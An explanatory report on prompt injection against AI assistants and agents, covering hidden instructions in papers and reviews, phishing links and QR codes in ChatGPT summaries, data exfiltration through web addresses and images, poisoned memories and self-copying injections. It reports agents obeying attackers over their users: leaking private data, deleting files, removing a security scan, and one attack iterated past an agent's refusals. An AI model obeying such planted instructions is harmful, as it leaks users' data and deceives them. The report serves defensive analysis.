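Showing that a text influenced the model isn't enough to distinguish a planted instruction from ordinary rewriting. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes research in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. A paired test would detect that effect just as it detects a planted instruction, even though the rewritten papers contain no instructions to the model. The rewriting may have made the papers clearer, or the writers may have learned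 which phrases raise AI reviewers' scores.

It helps to ask whether the text gives the model information or tells it what to conclude, and whether the author would be happy for the user to read it. The hotel's price table passes both tests and the hidden ranking instruction fails both. Hidden but accurate facts about the hotel are more debatable, as is a visible sentence asking AI assistants to recommend it. The buttons are also hard to classify. A careful user could read the whole prompt by hovering over the link, so the companies have not strictly hidden it, but users have no reason to look when the label mentions only a summary.

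### What has been fixed

Microsoft says it has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, including filters for known injections, measures to separate users' instructions from outside content, and a page where users can view and delete stored memories. In multiple cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Separating outside content seems less useful against the buttons, though, because their text arrives as if the user had written it.

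In publishing and the courts, the response has mostly been punishment. Li and colleagues note that ICLR, another leading AI conference, now treats hidden instructions to AI models as research misconduct. Punishment may deter authors and lawyers with reputations to lose, but it probably won't deter anonymous hotel reviewers.

A technical check can also screen documents before a model summarises them. Lin recommends extracting a document's text in the usual way, then using optical character recognition, which identifies letters from a picture of the page, and comparing the two versions. Harris Beach Murtha's account suggests that character recognition would also pick up white text on a white background, but a picture of such text contains nothing to recognise. The comparison should therefore expose white text, because it would appear only in the extracted version, and probably Li and colleagues'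 special font as well. It would not expose a visible instruction halfway down a long guest review, because both versions would contain it.

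## Malicious links shown to the user

A planted instruction can add a dangerous link to an answer that is otherwise accurate. The link may lead to a page that imitates a login form, collects card details or offers a harmful download. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to present a gift-card scam that relied on such a link.

### Three steps from the page to the click

Suppose a stranger has posted a review on the hotel page containing an instruction to end every summary with a link to a "members' discount". Three things must happen before the user can click the link.

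The malicious link's address has to come from the page, so the hotel could prevent the attack by removing web addresses from reviews. The chatbot's developer could also have the application delete them from the fetched text before the model receives it.

The model then has to repeat the address in its reply, although under OpenAI's Model Spec it should leave such a link out.

Finally, the interface has to turn the model's Markdown into a working link. The interface is conventional software that applies the same rule to every reply. If the developer programs it to show addresses as plain text, the user can still read the address, but clicking it does nothing.

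Breaking any one of these steps keeps a live link away from the user. Some harmful links appear without a planted instruction, so a defence against injection would not stop them. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) queried seven AI search products, including ChatGPT Search, about 100 websites from databases of known malicious sites. They found 47% of the responses risky, and 34% cited the harmful content directly. Including a site's address in the query raised the risk, while asking in ordinary language lowered it. Since the researchers built every query around a malicious site, these figures are a poor guide to the risk in an everyday search. But they also mention a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT Search that directed him to a fake website.

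A model can also produce a bad address with no malicious page involved. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. Morris reports in *Large Language Models Are Fueling a New Wave of Phishing Attacks* that more than a third of the answers were wrong or potentially dangerous. Some of the domains had no owner, so a criminal could have registered one and received visitors from the model. This is hallucination rather than injection, but the user still has to decide whether to trust a link in the answer.

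### Why the link looks trustworthy

The visible text of a Markdown link does not have to match its destination. The text can even be the hotel's real web address while the link leads to a different one. On a computer, a user can usually check the destination by holding the pointer over the link, but a phone has no pointer.

People can't tell where a QR code leads by looking at it. Scanning it also moves the user to a second device. A company's computers may have software that blocks known phishing sites, and a password manager may refuse to fill in a password on an unfamiliar domain, but neither protects someone who opens the address on a phone that lacks them.

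A fake warning gives the user a reason to act quickly. ChatGPT users have OpenAI accounts, so a notice about account security is plausible in ChatGPT. It would look much stranger among the guest reviews on the hotel's page.

People who have learned to spot phishing look at who sent a message and which site they are on. Those checks raise no suspicion here, because the user started the conversation and the browser's address bar correctly shows ChatGPT's domain. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, argue that people are inclined to ask whether an unexpected email is safe, but after giving an agent a task they mostly want to know whether it is done. The accurate summary above the link probably also helps the attacker.

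Criminals already exploit ChatGPT's reputation without using prompt injection. In September 2026, the security company Huntress reported on a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6", which attackers had set up on the real ChatGPT website to look like an official model. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the campaign targeted people searching for ChatGPT on Google. The custom GPT sent them to a fake security check that tricked them into running a harmful command on their own computers. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the resulting malware could access files, the screen, the webcam and the microphone. The attackers had written the custom GPT's instructions themselves, so they did not need prompt injection to override them.

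### The ChatGPhish demonstration

On 29 May 2026 the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish: The Page Is the Payload*, which demonstrates all three steps in ChatGPT. In March the company had shown that a malicious email could change Microsoft Copilot's summary of that email. The ChatGPT attack uses a web page instead. Email often passes through spam filters and link scanners before anyone opens it, but a user can ask for a summary of any page they visit.

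The researchers added an instruction to a project's README file on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They then opened the page in the Firefox browser, as a victim would, and used its option to summarise the page with ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary of the project, followed by a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account and a link to a website the researchers had chosen.

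In a second version, the notice came with a QR code instead of a link. The code was an image on a server the researchers controlled, and ChatGPT's interface fetched and displayed it automatically. A third version loaded an image through a link-shortening service to show that the request would still reach the researchers. The researchers then repeated the link and QR-code attacks with an ordinary web page about Kosovo, which they hosted themselves, to rule out the possibility that the attacks worked only on GitHub.

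When the interface loaded an image, the researchers' server recorded the exact time, the user's IP address (which identifies an internet connection), details of the browser and sometimes the page that had made the request. Permiso argues that an attacker could use these records to confirm that a particular person had read a certain page through ChatGPT, and then plan a more targeted attack.

These records did not include the conversation. Any website receives much of the same information from its visitors, and the user in the demonstration had already opened the page. The image is most useful to an attacker who can post text on someone else's site but can't see that site's visitor records, such as the author of a hotel review. It also reveals when the visitor asked ChatGPT for a summary.

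The tracking only required the user to open the page and ask for a summary, without clicking anything. Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti later called this the most unexpected finding. In the phishing versions, the user also had to click the link or scan the code, and a real attacker would then still have to get a password or something else of value on the next page.

Permiso's screenshots and server records show that the attack worked, but not how often it worked or whether anyone would have believed the notice. The post gives no success rate, and Permiso didn't test the attack on members of the public. The post also doesn't name the model behind ChatGPT or explain why the images loaded despite the safety check on images that OpenAI had introduced in December 2023. Willison described that check at the time in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*.

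### What OpenAI did with the report

Permiso first reported the problem on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a platform OpenAI uses to receive reports of security flaws. The next day OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible", saying it lacked enough detail to repeat the attack. Permiso had also alleged cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs inside a website, in the report's title. The published post doesn't demonstrate this, and Permiso dropped the term from the title of its next report.

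Permiso sent this revised report on 1 May with fuller instructions and screenshots. OpenAI first classified it as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. On 7 May Permiso asked to discuss the wider impact. Permiso's timeline shows no reply before the company published the research three weeks later.

All of this comes from Permiso, and OpenAI's reasoning is not public. The request for more detail was reasonable if the first report was as thin as OpenAI suggested. "Not Applicable" might mean that OpenAI saw this as model behaviour rather than a software flaw, but that is a guess. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment and published *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) without a reply.

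The "duplicate" label also comes closest to independent confirmation, because it implies that someone else had already reported the same or a similar flaw. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) states that the technology news site The Register reproduced the attack on the day of publication, but The Register's article doesn't support this.

It is unclear whether the attack still works. On 31 May, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) inferred from Permiso's timeline that OpenAI had not fixed the flaw, and neither company appears to have announced a fix since. The makers of BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, have patched a related flaw, in which a summary of a page with hidden instructions persuaded users to approve an authorisation request. The Hacker News (2026) lists it among several recent attacks on AI products.

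### The model or the interface?

In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Ahmeti argues that ChatGPhish was a trust boundary problem and "not fundamentally a model problem". A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted place and software should check it. He says that everyone already knows outside text can influence a model, and that attackers need only one attempt to get past its defences, so he would enforce security in the interface.

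If the model had ignored the planted instruction and nothing else had changed, the same interface would have displayed a harmless summary. The model's behaviour was therefore necessary for the attack, and it was a mistake by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec.

Suppose the model had followed the same instruction, but the interface had not loaded outside images or made links clickable. The tracking and the QR code would have failed, and the link would have appeared as plain text. But the false notice would still have appeared in ChatGPT's typeface, because restrictions on links and images don't remove false text, and an attacker could reword it to get the user to type in an address or call a phone number.

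Ahmeti's claim is therefore right about images, partly right about links and weakest on the fake warning. His practical argument is stronger, because a developer can make an interface block all outside images, but nobody can yet train a model to ignore every planted instruction.

Permiso blames the part of ChatGPT that displays replies for trusting Markdown from the summarised page. But the model first copies the page's links into its reply, and the display software receives only that reply. To treat copied links differently from the model's own, the application would have to track where each address came from.

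*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) points out that an application can already distinguish which parts of the model's input came from the developer, the user, the model's earlier replies or an outside document. It seems feasible for the application to compare every address in a reply with the addresses in the fetched page and mark the matches. It would have to do this when the reply first appears, because the paper's scheme treats the model's earlier replies as a separate category, so a planted link that the model had repeated would count as the model's own text in the next turn.

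The browser may also have contributed. Permiso says this isn't a Firefox bug and other browsers with similar features face the same risk. It doesn't say how Firefox passed the page to ChatGPT. If the text arrived as part of the user's message, as it does with "Summarize with AI" buttons, the model would have had less reason to treat it as untrusted.

### Do people click?

No published study appears to have measured how often people click on malicious links in a chatbot's answers. The closest research covers harmless links, bad advice from manipulated chatbots, and email phishing.

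People rarely click on the sources of AI summaries in web search. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. The participants made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, Google's summary above the results. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

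The study has some limitations. The researchers collected the search pages in April, after the browsing, and counted only the first three sources in each summary. They can't say that the summaries caused people to click less, although the difference remained after they adjusted for the person and some features of the query.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) found a higher rate in a small study of chatbots, in which 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates for any of the systems. Most references went unopened even though the task gave the students a reason to check them.

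Malicious links remain a risk despite these low click rates. A fake security notice gives the user a reason to click, while a citation only offers optional further reading. Even a 1% click rate on a popular page would produce about 1,000 clicks for every 100,000 summaries. The low rates also mean that few users open the sources that could expose a corrupted summary.

Other experiments tested whether people notice when a chatbot is working against them. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a Windows computer with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice for three tasks, then switched without warning to a model that the researchers had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. But the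 instructions told them to rely on the chatbot, they had no internet access to check its advice, and none of the tasks involved a link.

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a test in which about 11% of 108 older American volunteers clicked on phishing emails written by chatbots. There is no good way to convert that figure into a click rate for links in ChatGPT. A direct experiment would randomly assign people to see the same harmless test link in a chatbot's answer, on a web page or in an email, then compare how often each group clicked.

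### What the interface could do

Ahmeti proposes that interfaces should display links from a summarised page differently from the assistant's own, stop loading outside images automatically, and treat QR codes as web addresses rather than harmless pictures. Permiso tested none of these changes. The table shows how each main remedy should affect the different parts of ChatGPhish if the model still follows the planted instruction.

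| Remedy | Planted link | Tracking image | QR code | Text of the fake warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive links | Readable but not clickable | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Domain always shown | Clickable, with the destination visible | No effect | No effect unless the interface decodes it | No effect |
| Label for content from the page | Clickable but labelled | No effect | Labelled | Labelled, if the software recognises it |
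| Warning before a link opens | Clickable after a warning | No effect | No effect, because the phone opens it | No effect |
| No automatic images | No effect | Blocked | Blocked until the user loads it | No effect |

Making links inactive is the most reliable way to prevent a hasty click, but it also disables legitimate links. Someone who wants to book the hotel would have to copy the address by hand, and even fewer people would check sources. A compromise is to activate only links to the website the user asked about. That would stop a reviewer from sending people elsewhere. It would not stop an attacker who owns the page, and it would also disable the hotel's link to an outside booking service.

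Showing the domain next to every link deals with misleading link text. The domain should always be visible, since the students in Ouyang and Narechania's study held the pointer over fewer than a quarter of references. However, it only helps users who know the correct domain, and even a familiar one can mislead them. Tenable's researchers disguised phishing links as Bing addresses, according to ThreatCluster's *Researchers trick ChatGPT into prompt injecting itself*.

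A source label could correct the impression that OpenAI wrote the warning. But nearly everything in a summary comes from the page, so labeling all of it would give the user no useful information. The system would have to label only links and passages copied closely from the source, and a planted instruction could make the model paraphrase to avoid the label. A label also can't distinguish the hotel's real booking link from the attacker's, since both are on the page. The open problems listed in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) include showing users where content came from and writing warnings specific enough to change what people do.

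Li, Dai and colleagues tested warnings in an experiment where 303 people completed everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had manipulated, mostly through planted instructions. Some participants saw a single notice at the start, some saw a reminder beside each reply, and some got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual and counted "unsure" as noticing. The rates were 8.6% with the initial notice, 20% with the reminders and 25% with the interrupting alerts.

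Interruptions helped most when the problem was easy to check. In a web-search task, the share of people who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert, but in a travel-booking task it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. An alert that shows a link's real domain would probably be among the easier ones to check, while a general reminder that AI can make mistakes gives the user nothing to check.

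The exact differences are uncertain because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. People who missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took these messages as a sign that the system was protecting them.

An alert that appears only for suspicious links also needs a way to identify them. Luo and colleagues built a tool that dealt with about 83% of the high-risk answers in their tests, but it labelled 34% of harmless addresses as malicious. If one link in a thousand were malicious, the tool would flag more than 340 harmless links for each malicious one it caught, and users would soon learn to click through the warnings.

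eWeek recommends that users ask for summaries only of trusted websites and distrust any link, image or QR code in the answer unless it comes from a source they can verify. The second piece of advice is more useful because a reputable website can still contain malicious instructions. Permiso planted its instruction on GitHub, in a file that the project's author controls. An attacker could do the same on a well-known hotel's website if guests can post reviews there.

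## Leaked data, altered memory and injections that copy themselves

A chatbot connected to the user's email, files or stored memories already has private data, and an attacker can try to steal it by planting an instruction that tells the chatbot to send it to them. Security researchers call this exfiltration. A phishing link, by contrast, works only if the user clicks it and then gives something away. In most published cases of exfiltration, the data was sent as part of a web address.

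### How a web address carries data out

The first part of a web address names the server to contact. The rest is text sent to that server, usually to identify the page the visitor wants. For example, when someone searches a hotel's website for a room, the address of the results page often contains the city and the dates. The server uses this text to find the right results, and it commonly logs the addresses that visitors request.

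An attacker who runs a server can read its log of requested addresses. Suppose the user has connected a mailbox to the chatbot and asks for a summary of the hotel page, where a guest's review contains a planted instruction. If the instruction gets the model to produce a web address on the attacker's server that ends with the user's street and house number, the attacker receives those details as soon as any software opens the address. This works even if the page doesn't exist, because the request itself contains the data. Images can leak data in the same way, because software has to request an image from its address before displaying it.

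Willison calls the conditions that make data leaks possible the "lethal trifecta". The system has access to private data, it takes in text that an attacker could have written, and it can send data out.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* traces data leaks through images back to Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft was the first company to fix the flaw, followed by the makers of Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT.

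Researchers often classify these attacks by what the victim has to do. In a one-click attack, the victim only has to take one action with the attacker's material, such as opening a link or sharing a file. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes a one-click attack on Microsoft Copilot that let the attacker ask Copilot where the user lived or which files the user had opened that day. The user didn't have to type anything or connect any accounts. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

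A zero-click attack is set off by ordinary use of the product, without the victim doing anything with the attacker's material. The user may still have to do something, such as ask the chatbot to go through the day's emails, but no suspicious link or attachment is involved, so advice about not clicking on things doesn't help.

Researchers published four sets of findings about such leaks between June 2025 and January 2026:

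| Findings | Product | What the user did | Data exposed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Used Copilot after receiving an email | Anything in Copilot's context window | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT's Deep Research | Asked for research on recent emails | Personal details in a Gmail inbox | Early August 2025 |
| Tenable's seven findings | ChatGPT | Asked a question, requested a summary or clicked a link | Memories and chat history | Only some by November 2025 |
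| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT with connected accounts | Asked for help with Gmail, or shared a file | Emails, files, chat history and memories | 16 December 2025 |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's documents. It searches for relevant material and adds it to the context window, so an email from a stranger can end up beside confidential files. The security company Aim Labs found that such an email could make Copilot leak other data in the context window. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings on 11 June, after the fix.

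According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could extract any data from Copilot's context without needing the user to do anything specific. Rankiteo's *Aim Security* lists Outlook emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats among the data at risk.

Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack had to get past several of Microsoft's defences in turn, including a classifier for detecting injections and a measure that removed links from replies. Each might have stopped a simpler attack, but Aim Labs got past all of them with a single email.

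Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, which is debatable because the Bing Chat leak two years earlier also used images, which load without a click. Willison described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack he had seen in a dozen products. It mattered mainly because it worked against a major business product with several layers of protection. Microsoft says attackers obtained no sensitive user data through the flaw, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

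### Leaks from OpenAI's own servers

When a chat interface displays an image, the user's browser usually requests it, so a company that monitors its employees' browsers might notice a request to an unfamiliar server. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that did not use the browser.

Radware, a security company, attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for information and writes a report. The researchers connected it to a Gmail account and sent the account an email with a planted instruction. The inbox also held a message with an employee's name and address. When the user asked for research on that day's emails, Deep Research read both messages and sent the employee's details to the researchers' server.

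The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not intercept it, and nothing appeared on the screen. Radware also found that OpenAI restricted which images ChatGPT could load but did not similarly limit which addresses Deep Research could open.

Radware's first attempts failed because the agent flagged a plain request to send personal data elsewhere as malicious and the unfamiliar address as suspicious. The researchers revised the email repeatedly, helped by the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displays, until the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. They don't say how many tests they ran. A criminal could refine an email in the same way on his own account and send the victim only the version that worked.

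The researchers demonstrated the leak only with Gmail. They expected it to work with other services that Deep Research could read, such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub, which is plausible because text from all these services enters the same context window. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the danger, but OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability. OpenAI fixed it about seven weeks after Radware reported it on 18 June, without telling the researchers. Radware announced its findings on 18 September.

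OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from changing the web addresses it was given, so that it could no longer add private data to them. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware still got data out using only addresses that ChatGPT left unchanged.

ZombieAgent had a zero-click version, in which the instructions arrived by email, and a one-click version, in which the user shared a file with ChatGPT. Radware reported it on 26 September 2025. Four days later Bugcrowd confirmed that it had reproduced the attack. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware (2026) published it on 8 January.

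The headline of TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* exaggerates. Radware controlled what ChatGPT did with data the user had allowed it to read, but didn't obtain a password or lock anyone out of their account. That control could still be just as harmful as a takeover.

### A separate model for reading web pages

One way to prevent leaks is to keep private data away from the model that reads untrusted text. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) reports that ChatGPT did this by passing web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, which could not access the user's memories or conversation. An injection could therefore take over SearchGPT without reaching anything private.

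Although this separation kept private data from SearchGPT, it didn't keep an attacker's text from ChatGPT, because SearchGPT's answers became part of the conversation. Tenable planted an instruction on a web page that made SearchGPT include further instructions in its answer. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT read the conversation so far and followed those instructions.

This was one of Tenable's seven findings. Three others were ways for an attacker's instructions to reach the chatbot: a comment on a blog the user asked it to summarise, a website it found while answering a question, and a link that opened ChatGPT with a request already filled in. A fifth used a display bug to hide SearchGPT's added instructions from the user. The sixth was a weakness in OpenAI's check on links and images, which always accepted Microsoft Bing addresses, even though some of them forward visitors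 to other websites. The seventh concerned ChatGPT's memory.

None of these flaws would have been enough to steal much by itself, but Tenable combined several of them in one demonstration. After the user asked for a summary of a blog post and sent a follow-up message, ChatGPT sent private information to the researchers by loading a series of images. A user would have had little reason to think either message was risky.

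Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o but confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5, then the newest model. It had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. The published demonstrations, like Radware's, show that the attacks were possible but don't show that criminals were using them.

### Memories that keep an injection alive

An injection normally stops working once its text leaves the context window, but a saved memory can bring it back in later conversations. Greshake and colleagues showed this in their 2023 mock-up, and Tenable and Radware later showed it in ChatGPT itself.

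In Tenable's demonstration, which used GPT-4o, an injection made ChatGPT save a memory with instructions to leak private information with every response. The leak continued in new conversations and on later days, even if the user never returned to the original web page.

Tenable reports that ChatGPT's software added memories to the system prompt. OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt a high rank and to treat text from web pages as information without authority. A stranger's instruction on a web page therefore moves into the higher-ranked text if ChatGPT saves it as a memory. Tenable did not measure whether this made ChatGPT follow planted memories more readily, but it at least removes the marker that would have identified the text as coming from a web page.

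OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected accounts by preventing ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected account. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still use a connected account after using memory in the same chat, and that it would change its memories if a shared file contained instructions to do so. After the user had shared such a file once, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each new message.

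Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice. This attack could do damage without any data leaving the account. The answer would appear to be based on the victim's own history, and checking its medical facts might not reveal the problem, because the advice could be right for a patient who really had the false history.

A planted memory remains after the chat ends, until someone finds and deletes it. The same is true of the promotional notes that Microsoft found companies trying to plant through "Summarize with AI" buttons.

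### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) described a different way to prevent leaks through web addresses. OpenAI decided against letting ChatGPT open only well-known websites. This protection would be incomplete because many trusted sites can forward a visitor elsewhere, a weakness Tenable had exploited with Bing. A short list of approved sites would also produce frequent warnings, which users would learn to dismiss.

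OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the website's reputation. If an address was already public before the conversation and independently of it, it is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. The check works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
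2. When ChatGPT is about to open a page or load an image automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT can load it without asking the user.
4. If it isn't, the system either tells the model to try another website or shows the user a warning before anything opens the address.

The user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. They can then copy the link, open it or leave it alone.

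The hotel's public page describing its rooms would probably pass the check, but the same address with the user's name added to the end would not, even though both lead to the hotel's own website. The check would therefore flag a leak to a reputable site as well as a leak to an unknown one.

The check can also flag legitimate links. A private link to the user's booking confirmation shouldn't be in a public index, so ChatGPT would presumably treat it as unverified. Such addresses often contain personal information, so the warning would be accurate, but the user would have to judge whether the recipient was entitled to it. The check requires a click for a leak that previously needed none, but the data still reaches the attacker if the user approves the link.

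The check is meant to prevent ChatGPT from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it fetches. OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data. It also says the check doesn't guarantee that a page is truthful, that it contains no harmful instructions, that it won't try to trick the user, or that browsing is safe in every other respect.

That promise largely doesn't cover ChatGPhish, which was published four months later. Its false security notice was text in a reply, and its tracking image recorded a visit without sending any of the conversation. A public image can pass the check, but Permiso did not establish whether its own images had.

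An agent that can write emails, post messages or edit shared documents can also use them to send data out, without hiding it in a web address. It can send out a copy of the injection in the same way.

### Injections that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and researchers have applied the idea to planted instructions. In a mock-up by Greshake and colleagues, an email assistant sent a malicious message to the user's contacts. Later, researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built a worm from prompts that made a model reproduce them. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that they tested the worm on ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaVA and that it could extract personal data from email.

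ZombieAgent could also spread, but it relied on the attacker's server. It made ChatGPT collect email addresses from the inbox and send them to that server, which then emailed the same planted instruction to each address. ChatGPT didn't copy the injection itself, so shutting down the server would have stopped the spread.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a report on injections that made an agent copy them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June. OpenAI had been using GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection. It had given GPT-Red the additional goal of making the target carry out a task and also repeat the injection where others could read it.

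In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. The email contained instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent followed them, so its reply also contained the instructions. Replying in Spanish is harmless, but an attacker could have substituted a harmful task.

Other cases had worse consequences. A user asked an agent for a spreadsheet, but the source data contained a fake system warning that led the agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. In another test, an agent removed a security scan from the script that builds a piece of software. In a third, an agent followed a chain of messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and gradually moved from the user's task to the attacker's. It eventually sent messages to people the attacker had chosen and reposted the injection.

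CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) identifies the models used in three of the cases. In the email and file tests, both the attacker and the target were based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and Cross adds that the targets were internal research versions. The Slack test targeted the larger GPT-5.5, and another copy of GPT-5.5 found the attack. The weakness was therefore not confined to small models, although neither target was OpenAI's best model by the time the report appeared.

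All of this happened in simulations, where the agents' emails and file changes had no effect outside the test. OpenAI knows of no real attack. It says it published the findings because this type of injection is new, but the earlier worms used the same basic idea. The more novel part is that an automated attacker found working examples in the kinds of tasks companies now give to agents.

The examples also show only one agent reproducing an injection, as Cross points out, not a chain of agents infecting one another. In the email case, the reply went back to the address that had sent the injection, so it would have reached a new victim only if someone else had been copied in.

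Whether such an injection would spread depends on how many new victims each compromised agent produces. If an agent sends the injection to *n* new people, a fraction *p* of them have agents that read it, and a fraction *q* of those agents follow and copy it, the average number of new victims is

*R* = *n* × *p* × *q*.

As an invented example, suppose each compromised agent reaches 20 new people, 10% of them have an agent that reads the message, and 25% of those agents obey. *R* is then 0.5, and an outbreak compromises two agents on average, including the first, before it dies out. If each compromised agent reaches 100 new people instead, *R* is 2.5, and the number of compromised agents grows quickly until the injection runs out of new people or someone stops it.

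OpenAI's tests are evidence that *q* can be above zero for some models, but they don't give a value for *R*. Better training can lower *q*, while wider use of agents raises *p*. If training doesn't keep pace, an injection too weak to spread today could spread later with the same wording. OpenAI now includes self-copying among the goals it gives GPT-Red, and expects future models to resist such attacks better because their training will include them.

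### The Copilot for Word worm

Two months before OpenAI's report, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy demonstrated a self-copying injection in Copilot for Word, which can draft or edit a document using other documents as sources. He showed that an instruction planted in a source could make Copilot change the new document and copy the instruction into it.

The new document could then infect others. Willison (2026) quotes Måløy explaining that the spread can continue without the attacker's original file. Someone who deleted that file would therefore still have to find every document Copilot had made from it, and every document made from those.

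In Måløy's demonstration, the instruction, hidden in small white text, also changed figures. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, gives the example of a market analysis from the internet that alters a company's financial report. The person writing the report might trust the numbers because they seem to come from the analysis, and colleagues who reuse the report might never see the analysis.

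Unlike a zero-click email attack, this worm spreads only if someone chooses an infected document as a source and someone then uses the result with Copilot again. That makes it slower, but both steps are normal office work, and a template or standard report might serve as a source many times. CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self-propagating worm-like attack* describes the work as a proof of concept, and it does not show how far the worm would spread in a real company.

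Måløy first reported the problem to Microsoft in March 2026 and published it 144 days later, on 28 July. He withheld the exact text of the injection because it still worked, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. By then Microsoft had issued a patch and the underlying model had been upgraded, but neither had stopped the attack, as iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports. OpenAI's check on web addresses would not have helped, even if Microsoft had used it, because the instruction was inside the documents and the attack did not need to open a link.

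## How often attacks succeed, and what training has changed

Most of the evidence comes from demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often. AI companies and outside researchers have also published attack success rates, mostly since 2025. These range from almost zero to more than 90%, and much of the difference comes from what the testers counted.

### What a success rate counts

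Suppose a tester builds 20 scenarios, including the hotel page with an instruction planted in a review, and makes 50 attempts at each. If ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario, meaning the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, is 5% if all ten successes involved the hotel page and 50% if each involved a different scenario.

The rate per attempt applies to an attacker who gets one try with an average injection, while the rate per scenario applies to one who can keep trying until something works. The second case is often more realistic. Radware's researchers, for example, kept revising their email to Deep Research until it worked.

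Testers also have to decide whether the attacker can adapt. A fixed attack uses the same text every time, so it is easy to repeat and allows a fair comparison between models. An adaptive attacker changes its approach after failed attempts. The AI company Reflection reports both kinds of test in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A fixed message that posed as the user succeeded against its Beam model in 3.1% of runs on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. For the adaptive test, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Few of its attempts to inject instructions worked, but it found a successful attack in most scenarios.

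Some tests cover only the model, while others cover a whole product, including its filters, confirmation requests and limits on links. A model that follows a planted instruction may do no harm if the product blocks the resulting action.

An attack's success rate can also be low because the model often fails to complete tasks. Reflection's fixed attack succeeded in only 4.6% of runs against Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open model, on the second set of tasks. But that model completed just 22% of the same tasks when nobody was attacking it, which explains part of its apparent resistance.

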